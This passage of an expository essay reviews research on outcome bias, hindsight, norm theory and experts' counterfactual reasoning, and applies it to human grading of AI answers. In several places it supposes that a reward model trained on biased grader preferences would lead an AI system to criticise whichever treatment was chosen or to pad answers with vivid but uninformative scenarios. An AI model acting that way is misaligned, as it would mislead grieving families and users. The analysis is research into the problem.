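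Reviewers may also explain a score only by the quality of the work, even when the outcome influenced the score. For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors mark the reasoning of trainee general practitioners out of 10. In one case, a trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung, and the patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot. The average mark was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, and the usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6. Yet about 97 percent of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, and the marks did not change significantly when the supervisors scored the case again after writing their comments.

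### Does the outcome change the odds or the verdict?

A bad outcome could lower a rating in two ways. It could make the rater think that outcome had been more likely, which is hindsight bias, or it could lower the rating directly, without changing how likely the rater thought the outcome had been.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured both judgments in 191 Dutch doctors. The doctors read about emergency care and were randomly given a good outcome, a bad outcome, or no information about the outcome. The third condition, which Baron and Hershey's experiment and the 2023 replication lacked, makes it possible to tell whether a good outcome raises ratings or a bad outcome lowers them.

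| Case | Outcome reported | Doctors who called the care adequate | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | Good | 24% | 38.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |

In the abdominal case, where the care was good, the outcome affected judgments mostly when it was bad, by making doctors harsher. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, few doctors approved of it even without knowing the outcome, and learning of a good outcome made them more lenient. In a fourth case, a headache treated with excellent care, the outcome made no clear difference to either judgment.

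In all three cases in the table, a bad outcome raised the estimated risk and lowered the rating. This fits the first explanation, though it does not show that one change caused the other. Kneer and Skoczeń offer stronger support in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people, they found that harmful outcomes made harm seem more probable in retrospect, which led participants to blame the person who acted more. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2018) also attribute the effect of outcomes on moral judgments to differences in judged probability, in cases where each participant sees only one outcome.

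But changed estimates of the odds cannot easily explain the roulette wheel result, since everyone knew the chances and had no reason to doubt them. Every participant in the 2023 replication had correctly stated the 8 percent death rate before rating the decision, yet ratings still differed greatly depending on the outcome. In the study of the London Olympics, people's ratings of the decision also followed the outcome, largely regardless of how foreseeable they thought it was. Both explanations are probably partly right, with changed estimates mattering more when the odds are vague. If so, giving graders the correct survival rates would reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

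Attention may explain part of the remainder. In Experiment 2, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students how important various arguments were, such as the risk that the operation would kill the patient. When a doctor's decision had turned out well, the students gave relatively more weight to the arguments in its favour. This shift did not appear when the patient had decided or when the case was about a diagnostic test, although outcomes also affected ratings of those decisions. The comments in the 2023 replication show a similar pattern. Although the doctor made the choice in both versions, 29 people raised ethical objections when the operation failed, typically that the patient should have chosen, compared with 16 when it succeeded.

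### When a death is fair evidence

Reviewers outside the laboratory rarely know everything that the doctor knew. Suppose an operation kills 4 percent of patients with healthy lungs and 12 percent of those with damaged lungs, and equal numbers of each have the operation. The surgeon knew whether this patient's lungs were damaged, but the reviewer does not. Before hearing the outcome, the reviewer should put the risk at 8 percent. If the patient dies, the chance that the lungs were damaged rises from 50 to 75 percent, because patients with damaged lungs die three times as often. The reviewer's estimate of the risk that the surgeon accepted should then rise to 10 percent. If the patient survives, the estimate should fall only to about 7.8 percent.

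So a reviewer can reasonably think a little worse of the surgeon after a death. How much worse depends on whether a 12 percent risk would have made the operation a bad choice. If the operation would have been worth doing even at that risk, the death gives no reason to criticise the decision. The argument also fails if the patient's notes describe the lungs, because the reviewer then has the same information as the surgeon. And if nobody could have examined the lungs beforehand, the death is evidence only about the patient, not about the surgeon's judgment.

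Caplan's anaesthesiologists worked from summaries, so they could reasonably have taken a permanent injury as a hint that something had gone wrong that the summary left out. It is very unlikely that this justified a swing of about 30 points, but the study can't show how much of the swing was justified. Baron and Hershey's design can, provided that the students believed what they read. If they doubted it without good reason, their ratings were still biased.

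Researchers have disagreed about how much of this is bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?*, criticised studies that had not shown that people were wrong to judge by outcomes. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes: Why Is It Interesting?*, replied that the criticism rested on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "bad decisions lead to bad outcomes" to "this bad outcome came from a bad decision". That argument is invalid as a proof, but a bad outcome can still be some evidence of a bad decision. The example of the lungs shows how weak that evidence may be. Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people use outcomes without deciding whether they are right to. That is reasonable for psychology, but a company that trains a model on people's ratings needs to know whether the raters are right to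 use outcomes.

The defence applies differently to someone who grades an AI system's answer. The grader may know less than the surgeon did, but usually sees the same question as the model, including that the patient died. The model has no private knowledge that the outcome could reveal. A good answer should use the death as evidence about the patient, and the grader should check whether it gives that evidence the right weight. Graders can also learn something new from outcomes about whether advice works, which is why some researchers deliberately show them simulated outcomes.

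### "The other treatment would have been better"

Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with a certain heart condition survive the year with surgery, and 80 of every 100 survive with tablets. A doctor knows these rates, has no reason to think the patient is unusual, and chooses surgery. The patient dies, and the family asks an AI system whether tablets would have been better.

Surgery was the better choice despite the patient's death, because it saves 10 more people in every 100 than tablets do. But the family may want to know whether this patient would have lived on tablets, and the survival rates aren't enough to establish that. The answer depends on why 10 in 100 patients die after surgery. If their hearts are too weak for either treatment to help, none of them would have survived on tablets. If they die from operating-room accidents unrelated to how they would respond to tablets, about 8 of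 the 10 would have survived. The rates are even compatible with all 10 surviving on tablets.

Surgery can therefore have been the right choice even if the patient would probably have lived on tablets. An accurate answer includes both survival rates, the fact that surgery offered the better chance, and how the patient's prospects on tablets depend on the cause of death. Survival on tablets would have been more likely if the surgeon accidentally cut an artery, and less likely if the patient had advanced heart failure.

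"Tablets would have been better" sounds right because the patient's death makes the comparison unfair. Surgery had the worst possible result, so tablets cannot look worse for this patient, however poor their record. The grader compares a certain death with an 80 percent chance of survival on tablets, but the doctor had to choose between that chance and a 90 percent chance with surgery. If the doctor had prescribed tablets and the patient had died, surgery would have looked better by the same reasoning.

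Direct evidence that people judge what-if claims in this way is thinner than the evidence about ratings of decisions. The students in the gambling experiment knew how the rejected option would have turned out, so they did not have to imagine it. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, came closer to testing what-if claims by asking 212 people about hospital accidents that ended in little or no harm, severe harm or death. Ratings of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 out of 5 for the mildest outcome to 3.25 for the worst, and the effect was weaker among people with expertise in patient safety. But ratings of how avoidable the accident was, a judgment about what could have happened instead, stayed at about 4 whatever the outcome. Those ratings were already high, and every scenario contained a mistake by the staff or the system, so the result may not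 hold for a sound decision that ended badly. The difference is still a reason to measure judgments of responsibility and avoidability separately.

If graders favour the treatment that the patient did not have, the errors will not cancel out in training, because families seldom ask such questions after a recovery. The preference data would contain many deaths after surgery and many on tablets, and in both cases graders would reward answers that recommend the other treatment. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward criticism of whichever treatment the doctor chose. An AI system trained with that reward model would tell the families of patients who died after surgery that tablets had been the better choice, although giving everyone tablets would double the number of deaths.

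## Norm theory: why unusual events are easier to imagine away

A family that asks whether tablets would have been better than surgery is considering only one alternative. But most events could have gone differently at many points, and anyone who thinks "if only" has to pick one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to pick the unusual parts of a story.

### Mr Jones drives home

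In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) gave students at the University of British Columbia a story about Mr Jones, a 47-year-old banker who dies on his way home from work. As he often does, he brakes for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes, he starts to cross, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs rams his car at top speed. In the days that follow, his family and their friends keep thinking "If only...", and the students had to complete the thought.

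In one version, Mr Jones left work at his regular time but drove home along the shore to enjoy the view on a very clear day. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do chores for his wife, who was ill. The table shows what the students changed in their first answer.

| What the student changed | Unusual route (65 answers) | Unusual departure time (62 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
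| The departure time | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| What he did at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The teenage driver's presence | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

Of the 59 answers that changed either the route or the time, 49 put the unusual feature back to normal. But only about a quarter of all answers to the second version undid the departure time, and the amber light and the driver each came up more often. Later accounts often overstate the result. For example, Byrne (2016), in *Counterfactual Thought*, a review of the field, writes that most people undo the route in the first version and the departure time in the second.

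No student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, even though the least likely part of the story was that two vehicles met at that spot and moment. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people do not search for the most improbable condition and remove it. They compared imagining alternatives to cross-country skiing, where going down from a peak is easier than climbing up to it. A "downhill" change removes something surprising, such as the drive along the shore. People make few "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely, and they never seem to swap one arbitrary value for another, such as 5:31 for 5:30.

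Few students removed the drugged driver either, although he was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky suspected this was because the students were thinking about Mr Jones's family. They wrote a new ending in which the driver, a boy named Tom, quarrels with his father, grabs some keys from the living room table and drives off. Of the students who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68 percent removed Tom from the scene, mostly by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28 percent of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all. A user who asks an AI system "What could I have done differently?" similarly directs attention to their own choices, so graders may find it natural for the answer to dwell on those choices, even if somebody else's mattered more.

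### How an event brings alternatives to mind

Kahneman and Miller generalized these observations into norm theory. Psychologists had usually explained surprise by the expectations people form before an event. Kahneman and Miller proposed that people also construct a standard of comparison afterward, and that the event itself determines what that standard includes.

An event brings to mind a set of memories of similar occasions, along with imagined versions of what might have happened. Some features of the event stay the same throughout this set, and those that vary are called mutable. The mind then combines the set into a norm, which records how available each value of a feature is. Kahneman and Miller define the normality of a value as its availability divided by that of the most available value.

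Suppose the crash on the shore road brings to mind nine drives home by the regular route for every one along the shore, all equally vivid. The regular route then has a normality of 1 and the shore road a normality of 1/9, or about 0.11. The shore road seems unusual, and the regular route comes to mind easily as an alternative. A crash on the regular route mostly brings to mind other drives on that route, which do not suggest a different way home. This is why exceptions bring the routine to mind more readily than the reverse.

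Normality differs from probability. The probabilities of the two routes must add up to 1, but one route can become more normal without the other becoming less so. A more detailed event can also be more normal than a simpler one. People may be more surprised to hear that the favourite in a tennis match lost the first set than to hear that the favourite lost the first set and won the match. The second report includes the first, so it cannot be more probable.

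What-if answers often have several steps, so the same confusion could lead graders to overrate them. Kahneman and Tversky suggested, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on the number of steps. An answer might run through ten steps, starting with a company hiring a different manager, who cancels a project, which frees up money. If each step has a 95 percent chance of following from the one before, a grader who looks for a weak step won't find one, even though the whole sequence has only about a 60 percent chance of happening.

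Unusualness is only one of the things that make a feature mutable. When Kahneman and Miller's student Read asked people to change the result of a card game by altering one card, most strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. People also undo actions more easily than failures to act. When 138 people compared an investor who lost $1,200 by switching shares with one who missed out on $1,200 by not switching, 92 percent said that the one who switched would feel more regret.

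It can also be hard to say which behaviour was unusual. Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, separates a person's own past behaviour, what others expect in that situation or role, and the norms of the wider society. In four experiments, each of the three separately affected how much regret people expected after an action compared with a failure to act, and the effects added up. If a hospital breaks with its own routine to follow national guidelines, norm theory alone does not predict whether a grader would want to undo the new practice or the old one.

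### Hitchhikers, a car accident and a robbery

Kahneman and Miller tested the exceptionality effect with short stories. In one, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and is robbed. Of 138 people, 88 percent expected Mr Jones, who had broken his habit, to feel more regret, but 77 percent thought that other people would criticise Mr Smith more.

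In another story, two men had similar accidents on the way home, one on his regular route and the other on an unusual one. Of 92 people, 82 percent thought that the man on the unusual route would be more upset.

In a third study, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland asked people how much compensation a man should receive after being badly injured in a shop robbery. People awarded over $100,000 more if he had gone to an unfamiliar shop because his regular one was closed, even though they judged the chance of being shot to be equally low in both.

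Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated all three studies with 684 Americans in two preregistered experiments. The results for the first two stories, which 342 of them read, were almost the same as before. In the hitchhiker story, 92 percent expected the man who broke his routine to feel more regret, and 81 percent did in the accident story.

The compensation result failed to replicate twice. The original effect was d = 0.36, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.68. In the first replication, it was 0.09. Many participants had chosen amounts close to the "typical award" of $500,000 mentioned in the question, so Kutscher and Feldman removed that figure and tried again with 342 new people. The effect was then 0.05. The 1986 article did not print the story, so Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct it, and a lost detail could have mattered. But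 the same participants did expect the victim to feel more regret when he was in the unfamiliar shop (d = 0.50 and 0.56), so the reconstructed story could produce an exceptionality effect.

People may therefore expect a victim to feel strong regret over an unusual choice without thinking he is owed more money. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that a question about compensation makes people try to be objective, like a judge or juror. A grader who scores an AI answer for accuracy is arguably closer to the juror than to someone guessing how a victim feels. If so, unusual events should affect graders less than the large regret effects suggest.

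Responses to the accident story also hint that people can separate their feelings about an event from their judgment of how far it was due to chance. Participants rated how far each man's accident was "just a random coincidence", and the averages, 5.74 and 5.67 out of 7, were too close to distinguish. Yet when they had to choose which man was unluckier, two thirds chose the one on the unusual route.

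### Comparing two cases side by side

The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of method. *Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combines the results of 48 studies and reports effects as g, which is d corrected for small samples.

| Kind of study | Number of studies | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judgment concerns one behaviour, all measures | 35 | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
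| The same, counterfactual thoughts only | 5 | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| People compare both behaviours side by side | 13 | 1.98 | 1.57 to 2.38 |

The 0.39 figure is the most relevant to what-if claims, because those five experiments measured "if only" thinking itself. An effect of that size means the average person who read about an exception would show more of this thinking than about 65 percent of those who read about a routine. The figure is also among the least certain, because it comes from so few experiments. Only seven of all the studies had more than 100 participants, and every study took place in the United States, Britain, Canada or France. One test for publication bias suggested that eight studies with weaker results were missing, although most corrections left the overall estimate between 0.55 and 0.60. Fillon and colleagues expected stricter routines to produce a larger effect,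 as norm theory implies, but did not find this.

Fillon and colleagues think the side-by-side figure exaggerates the effect, because the comparison creates an artificial contrast. In everyday life, people rarely see two men have the same accident on different roads. Fillon and colleagues also left out participants who answered "not sure" or "same", which makes the figure even larger.

Another reason to expect large numbers from this design is that a choice between two men records which of them people think is more upset, but not by how much. If everyone thought the man on the unusual route was very slightly more upset, the result would be the same as if everyone thought he was much more upset, because they would all choose him either way.

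Pairwise grading of AI answers is also a side-by-side comparison. Suppose two answers about an accident are equally well supported, but one blames the unusual route and the other blames something routine. If 81 percent of graders choose the first, a reward model trained with the usual formula for preference data will learn to score it about 1.45 points higher, even if each grader thought the two answers were nearly equally good. This effect would differ from graders' preference for familiar text, because an answer can undo an unusual event in unfamiliar words.

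Nobody appears to have tested this parallel, and it is imperfect. The participants in these studies compared two people's feelings, whereas graders compare two answers about the same event. Side-by-side judgment can also correct errors. Kahneman and Miller describe a study in which one group rated a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, and another rated the same bet with an added 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents. The second bet is worse, but its average rating was 14.4 out of 20, against 9.4 for the first. When people rate bets of both kinds in one series, they tend to rate those with no possible loss higher. Comparison helps there because people can see the relevant difference, but comparing two what-if answers does not necessarily show which has better evidence.

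### The road Mr Jones did not take

Suppose one in 100,000 drives on each road ends in a fatal crash. Mr Jones takes the shore road and dies. If he had taken his regular route, he would have avoided the truck and faced only the ordinary risk of that road, so his chance of surviving would have been 99.999 percent. Now suppose he dies on his regular route instead. His chance of surviving on the shore road would also have been 99.999 percent. The claims that he would have lived on the other road are equally well supported in the two cases, but the first comes to mind much more easily.

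Both claims are also nearly uninformative. Fatal crashes are so rare that almost any change would have saved him, including a ten-second delay to look for his keys, so the route had no special importance.

Suppose now that the shore road is safer than his regular route, with one fatal crash in 200,000 drives, and that Mr Jones takes it and dies. He would still almost certainly have lived if he had gone home the regular way. But "he should have kept to his regular route" is wrong, because a million drives on that route would lead to about ten deaths, compared with five on the shore road. People still find the advice appealing because the accurate claim about this one drive seems to support it.

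When an outcome is common, it may still have been likely without the unusual step that preceded it. For example, a company that always tests its products on customers might skip the test once and see the product fail. If 60 percent of similar products fail without a test and 55 percent fail with one, the missing test explains little. The claim "If only they had tested it as usual, it would have succeeded" is then weak, but easy to believe because the missing test stands out.

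If graders favour answers of this kind, their errors would lean against unconventional choices. Outcome bias counts against any choice that ended badly, but the exceptionality effect would make graders harsher about a new treatment that failed than about a standard one that failed just as often. A model trained on their choices might learn to recommend the conventional option after an unconventional one went wrong, and to recommend an unconventional option much less often after a conventional one went wrong. This is an inference from studies of regret and "if only" thoughts, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

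### Why people look for the unusual

Attention to unusual events can also be sensible, because every event depends on countless conditions and an explanation has to select from them. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, give the example of a forest fire, which needs both a lightning bolt and the oxygen in the air. People name the lightning as the cause. Naming the oxygen would also be correct, but nobody could do anything with that information. Kahneman and Miller hold that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise, so oxygen counts as the cause of a fire only where its presence is abnormal.

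"If only" thoughts can also improve what people do next. Byrne describes pilots who, after a near miss, thought about what they could have done differently and made specific plans to prevent another. In other experiments, people who considered how they could have done better at anagrams worked longer on the next set and solved more.

Byrne also points out that people do not confuse the thing they undo with the cause. In a version of the Jones story with a drunk driver, they name the driver as the cause of the crash but still write "if only he had taken his usual route". On Byrne's account, people explain an outcome by picking out strong causes that go together with it, but when they think "if only", they look for a way to prevent it. Taking the usual route would have prevented this crash, but it would help prevent future crashes only if the shore road is more dangerous.

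Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, offer a precise account of how normality affects causal judgment. In one story they discuss, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist without one to write down an important message. People blame the professor more if professors are not allowed to take pens, even though both took one in either case. "Normal" here means permitted as well as common.

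They propose that people judge a cause by imagining different scenarios, and imagine normal ones more often. Sometimes people imagine that the professor leaves the pen alone, and check whether the problem disappears. It always does, since both pens had to go. At other times they imagine that the professor takes the pen while everything else varies, and check whether the problem still occurs. It does so only if the assistant takes one too. If p is how often people imagine the professor taking a pen, and a is how often they imagine the assistant doing so, the professor's causal strength is

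(1 − p) × 1 + p × a.

Let a be 0.8. If professors are allowed to take pens and p is 0.9, the professor's causal strength is 0.82. If they are not allowed to and p falls to 0.3, the professor's causal strength rises to 0.94.

The same reasoning makes a less obvious prediction for cases where either action alone would have caused the problem. Leaving the professor out then never removes the problem, so the formula reduces to p, and the forbidden action should seem *less* of a cause than the permitted one (0.3 against 0.9). Icard and colleagues found this reversal in two new experiments, which is good evidence that people do more than blame whoever broke a rule. But the team presents the formula as a model of how people judge and says explicitly that it does not rest on a view of what causal strength is, so its success cannot show that the judgments are accurate. In *Assessing alternative models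 of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), researchers asked people both what would have happened and which cause was responsible in a realistic situation with uncertain causes. The leading models did well, but none predicted the full range of answers.

The defence works best as advice about where to look first. A departure from routine is worth examining early when the routine exists to reduce risk. If a pilot skips a checklist and the plane crashes, the omission is a good candidate for the cause, since airlines introduced checklists to prevent crashes. Mr Jones's regular route was only a habit, so leaving it isn't evidence of danger. A grader therefore has reason to prefer an answer that starts with the skipped checklist, but should still ask how often such crashes happen when pilots complete it.

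People can take such evidence into account. Byrne describes a study by Petrocelli and colleagues of a game show contestant, Sam, who picks the wrong one of three doors. To win, Sam would have had to pick the right door and then answer a trivia question. Participants held Sam more responsible for losing when he had nearly picked the right door and knew a lot about the topic of the question. They considered both whether he could easily have picked the right door and whether he would then have won.

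People are also less inclined to imagine the routine event when a story supplies another alternative. In an experiment by Dixon and Byrne, a gambler who usually places medium bets places a small one, and participants learn that a large bet would have turned out better. Participants then imagine him placing the large bet, even though it would have been just as unusual for him. Similarly, if an AI answer describes a promising but unconventional option in detail, a grader might find that option easier to imagine.

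Graders may nonetheless be more inclined than the people involved to imagine a personal choice having been different. Girotto and colleagues had participants choose between envelopes that contained an easy or a difficult sum. Those who failed to solve theirs in time wished for more time or for pen and paper. People who only read about the task imagined a different choice of envelope instead. Observers who watched someone else do the task responded like the participants. A grader usually knows the user's situation only from a written description, so an answer that blames the user's decision may seem more reasonable to the grader than to anyone who was there.

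## Historians and foreign-policy experts judging how history could have gone

Unlike the students who imagined Mr Jones taking another road, historians and foreign-policy experts usually have theories about their subject, and a claim about how events could have gone may support or weaken those theories. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying political experts in 1984, asked such people to judge counterfactual claims directly.

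### The what-if claim in "Reagan won the Cold War"

In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls what American experts expected of the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s. Liberals feared President Reagan was driving it towards a harder line, while conservatives thought its system could not change. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or the collapse that followed in 1991. Afterwards, conservatives said Reagan's pressure had caused the collapse, and liberals said it would have happened anyway because the Soviet economy was failing.

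Each explanation depends on a counterfactual claim, although both sound like statements of fact. If Reagan had lost the 1980 election, Jimmy Carter would have had a second term, and Walter Mondale might have followed him. The conservative explanation implies that the Soviet Union would then have lasted longer, while the liberal one implies that it would have collapsed at much the same time. Everyone knew the outcome, but people's theories determined what they thought would have happened without Reagan.

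### Almost wrong and almost right

A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took a very different course. Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* reports two studies of professional observers of world politics. In the first, experts tended to reject close-call claims that undermined their preferred explanation of the past. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept claims that the predicted event had almost happened, which protected their forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple explanations and definite answers.

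The experts who most disliked ambiguity rejected claims that history had almost gone differently when these threatened a theory, but welcomed them when they helped defend a forecast. A general dislike of what-if questions could explain the first response but not the second.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001) extended this work in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. A covering law is a general rule that explains an event as one instance of a pattern. Their experts judged episodes including the outbreak of the First World War, the outcomes of both world wars and the absence of a third. One covering law, nuclear deterrence, holds that states with nuclear weapons avoid fighting each other because neither would survive. An expert who uses it to explain the absence of a third world war has a reason to reject the claim that nuclear war would have followed if President Kennedy had bombed the Soviet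 missiles in Cuba in 1962, as his more aggressive advisers urged. Experts strongly committed to a covering law were more likely to reject claims like this one, as were those who preferred settled explanations.

An expert whose forecast failed has a motive to argue that events could easily have gone the other way. Someone who had predicted that the Communist Party would stay in power in Moscow could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and argue that better-organised plotters would have saved it. The argument might be correct, but the same person would probably have been less interested in the plotters' mistakes if they had predicted that the Party would fall.

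These results are mostly correlations. Experts who believe strongly in deterrence may have read more of the evidence for it, so the studies don't show that their judgments were less accurate than other people's.

### When a theory is a good reason to reject a claim

An expert may be right to reject a claim because a theory rules it out. Someone who hears that Luxembourg could easily have conquered Germany in 1914 does not need to examine each proposed battle. Tetlock (1998) acknowledges that people can see a refusal to consider close calls as either closed-mindedness or a sound use of knowledge.

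Whether the refusal is sound depends partly on the evidence for the theory. Physicists can reject a perpetual-motion machine because a vast number of other observations support the laws of thermodynamics. The evidence for nuclear deterrence comes from a few decades and a handful of crises, and the Cuban missile crisis is one of the most important. If that crisis very nearly ended in nuclear war, it supports the theory much less than if war was never likely. An expert who uses deterrence theory to deny that war was close, and then counts the peaceful ending as strong evidence for the theory, is arguing in a circle.

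Another sign that an expert is defending a belief is that their confidence in it stays the same after several failed predictions, each of which they say almost came true. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in a theory that gave an event a 90 percent chance, while the rival theory gave it 30 percent. If the event does not happen, the expert's confidence should drop to about 36 percent by Bayes' rule. Independent evidence that the event almost happened, such as a very narrow vote, could justify a smaller drop.

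In a 1999 paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock described imaginary archive discoveries to experts and varied what the discoveries showed. The experts found ways to discount those that conflicted with their views. Some extra doubt is reasonable, because a surprising document is more likely to be a forgery or a misreading than an unsurprising one. But people who doubt a document should still shift their views slightly toward what it shows, and their doubts should not disappear when a document of the same quality supports what they already believe.

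Scored forecasts offer a way to check an expert's judgment without relying on the disputed episode. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe that forecasters whose predictions fail can always say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Tournaments make these defences harder to sustain, because competitors state their probabilities in advance, organisers compare them with what happens, and those who keep losing face growing pressure to reconsider. An expert with a good record is more credible when rejecting a what-if, although success at forecasting elections might not carry over to the causes of wars. Confidence alone is a poor guide, since events that experts in Tetlock's early tournaments called 85 percent likely happened roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time.

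In preference data, outcome bias pushes most graders in the same direction, whereas this kind of bias would push experts with opposing theories in opposite directions, so their errors would partly cancel on a mixed panel. But suppose two answers about the Soviet collapse are equally well supported, one crediting Reagan and the other the failing economy, and 70 percent of the panel holds the first view. If every grader chooses the answer that fits their own view, the usual reward model will learn to score the first about 0.85 points higher. With the opposite majority, it would score the second higher by the same amount. This is an inference, since Tetlock's experts were not grading AI answers.

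### Six ways the missile crisis could have become a war

When Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to imagine particular what-if scenarios in detail, many came to see alternative outcomes as more plausible than their theories suggested. But the exercise also led them to assign too much probability to too many scenarios, so that their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than 100%.

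The experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis from October 16, 1962, when Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles, to its end on October 29. For each point in that period, they judged how likely some peaceful ending was and how likely a more violent one was. One of the two had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1. When the experts judged all the violent endings as a single category, the sum was only slightly more than 1.

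The researchers also divided the violent endings into six kinds. The fighting could have stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and in each case there could have been fewer than 100 casualties, 100 or more with conventional weapons only, or 100 or more with nuclear weapons. Experts' estimates for the six kinds added up to much more than the estimate for violence as a whole, a pattern psychologists call the unpacking effect. With the probability of peace included, the total was well above 1.

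The table uses invented figures to show how it happens.

| Ending of the crisis | Judged as one category | Judged as six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 70% | 70% |
| Violent, of any kind | 30% | |
| Caribbean only, under 100 casualties | | 12% |
| Caribbean only, 100 or more, conventional | | 9% |
| Caribbean only, nuclear | | 4% |
| Wider fighting, under 100 casualties | | 6% |
| Wider fighting, 100 or more, conventional | | 8% |
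| Wider fighting, nuclear | | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 116% |

None of the six figures looks unreasonable by itself, but they add up to a 46 percent chance of violence, which is incompatible with a 70 percent chance of peace. Before the crisis ended, someone who held these beliefs would have been willing to pay $1.16 for seven betting slips, one for each possible ending. Exactly one slip would have paid $1, so they would have lost 16 cents whatever happened.

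Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. On this account, people judge a possibility A against its alternative B by the evidence that each description brings to mind:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the strength of that evidence, or support. If "a violent ending" has a support of 3 and "a peaceful ending" has 7, violence gets 30 percent. A list of six kinds of fighting reminds people of particular dangers, such as a clash at sea or an invasion. If this doubles the support for violence to 6, its probability rises to 6/13, or 46 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the crisis.

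The inconsistency doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Perhaps 46 percent is too high, but 30 percent could also be too low, because people who know that the crisis ended peacefully may overlook ways it could have gone badly. In that case, considering detailed scenarios corrects the omission. Tetlock and Lebow therefore recommend relying on neither the first impression nor the longest list of scenarios. They define good judgment as a balance between what people think when they ask why the actual outcome happened and what they think when they ask why the alternatives did not.

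Open-minded experts are also prone to this effect. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas foxes and those who rely on one big idea hedgehogs. In his forecasting research, hedgehogs did no better than random guessing and foxes did modestly better. But in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reports that foxes, who were less inclined to dismiss a what-if claim for the sake of a theory, were more prone to inflate probabilities when they unpacked alternative histories into detailed scenarios.

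Detail can thus make a what-if answer more credible, which works against hindsight bias. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance that the missile crisis would have led to fighting, and a grader who knows that it did not puts the chance at 15 percent. After reading an AI answer that describes six routes to war, the grader might move to 30 percent, but might just as easily move to 45. The two biases do not reliably cancel, because the effect of detail depends on how many scenarios the answer describes and how vividly.

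An answer that describes several scenarios may explain the outcome less neatly than one that gives a single cause, but the missile crisis experiment suggests that it can also make a different outcome seem more likely. A model could therefore learn to add detail that contains no new evidence. If the answer gives a probability for each scenario and for nothing changing, and these total 100%, a grader can at least see when the details have inflated the estimate.

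### Scoring what-if forecasts in simulated worlds

Nobody could score the experts' judgments about Cuba for accuracy, because the crisis happened only once. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to get around this problem with a programme described in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. Intelligence agencies review their failures and draw conclusions such as "the analysts would have avoided this if they had double-checked their assumptions". These conclusions can become part of training and standard practice, but IARPA noted that there was little research on whether they were accurate.

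FOCUS used simulations, in which the alternative can be played out. Tetlock, who took part, says in the interview that IARPA chose the strategy game Civilization 5 because, like real history, it is complex, partly random and sensitive to earlier events. Teams might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war under different circumstances. They also had to avoid assuming that countries in the game behave like real ones.

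According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions in the programme, and the programme helped analysts answer questions about how history could have gone differently. The agency's summary gives no figures to support this. No full report of the results appears to be public, so it is not known how accurate the participants were or how much the methods helped them.

The closest thing to a published result is a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. The poster does not name FOCUS, but it describes a recent counterfactual forecasting competition, and IARPA funded the work. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days analysing simulated games and answered 18 what-if questions, six about each of three scenarios. Participants studied what had happened in the original game and in similar cases. They then listed at least five causal factors,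 made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised their forecast.

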